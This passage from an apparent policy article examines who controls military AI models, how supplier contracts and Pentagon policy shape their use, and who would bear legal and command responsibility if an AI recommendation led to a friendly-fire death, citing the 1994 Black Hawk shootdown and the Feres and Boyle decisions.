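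A supplier can have the right to refuse certain uses in advance without having the power to switch off the model. If the army runs a fixed copy on its own computers, the supplier cannot switch it off, but the contract could still exclude some uses. The supplier would also keep some influence over the fixed copy, because the way it trained the model affects which requests the model refuses.

The June memorandum favours the government over its AI suppliers. It requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. This could protect friendly troops, because a supplier could not quietly replace a version that testers had approved. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security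 Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the department now uses, have presumably accepted "any lawful use", since Hegseth's policy requires suppliers to do so. Their contracts may still differ in ways that affect safety, such as who can adjust a model's filters and whether the supplier must report known faults. A contract that bars a model from controlling weapons only where Pentagon policy requires human control offers limited protection, because the department could permit new uses by revising Directive 3000.09 without changing the contract.

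None of these terms addresses the most likely way for friendly fire to happen. Anthropic's limits would have allowed an agent that recommends shelling the farm, because it is not a fully autonomous weapon, and the recommendation is also a lawful use.

### Who answers for a friendly-fire death?

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This follows military tradition and gives commanders a reason to be careful. But it does not settle how much each person should answer for. In the A Company example, that would depend on what went wrong:

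| What went wrong | Who would have most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The screen showed a 40-minute-old position, and the officer approved the strike without calling the company | The officer who approved it |
| The officer had only seconds per strike, or was using a tool approved only for summaries | The commander who set the pace or allowed the use |
| The display hid the age of the report, and nobody had tested it with late reports | The officials who tested and approved the system |
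| The supplier knew that the model dropped timestamps and did not tell the army | The supplier |

Several of these failures could occur together, and shared responsibility can end with nobody being punished. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force court-martialled only one person, an officer on the AWACS, and the court acquitted him.

Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement, however much the AI contributed, so officers could not blame the software. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, who might be responsible for thousands of strikes and know nothing about the one on the farm. Investigators would still have to find out whether the officer who approved that strike had a fair chance to notice the error.

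Families would find it hard to win compensation in court. Under the Supreme Court's *Feres* decision of 1950, US service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. In *Boyle* (1988), the court also protected military suppliers from many claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. A general-purpose model may not fit this defence, because the government did not specify in detail how it should behave. The warning condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known faults. Courts have yet to apply these rules to a death caused by a language model's advice.

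Any inquiry would need the target-selection records that the Senate defence bill and Schiff's bill would require. Without them, the officer who approved the strike would probably take most of the blame, because that officer's signature might be the only evidence left.
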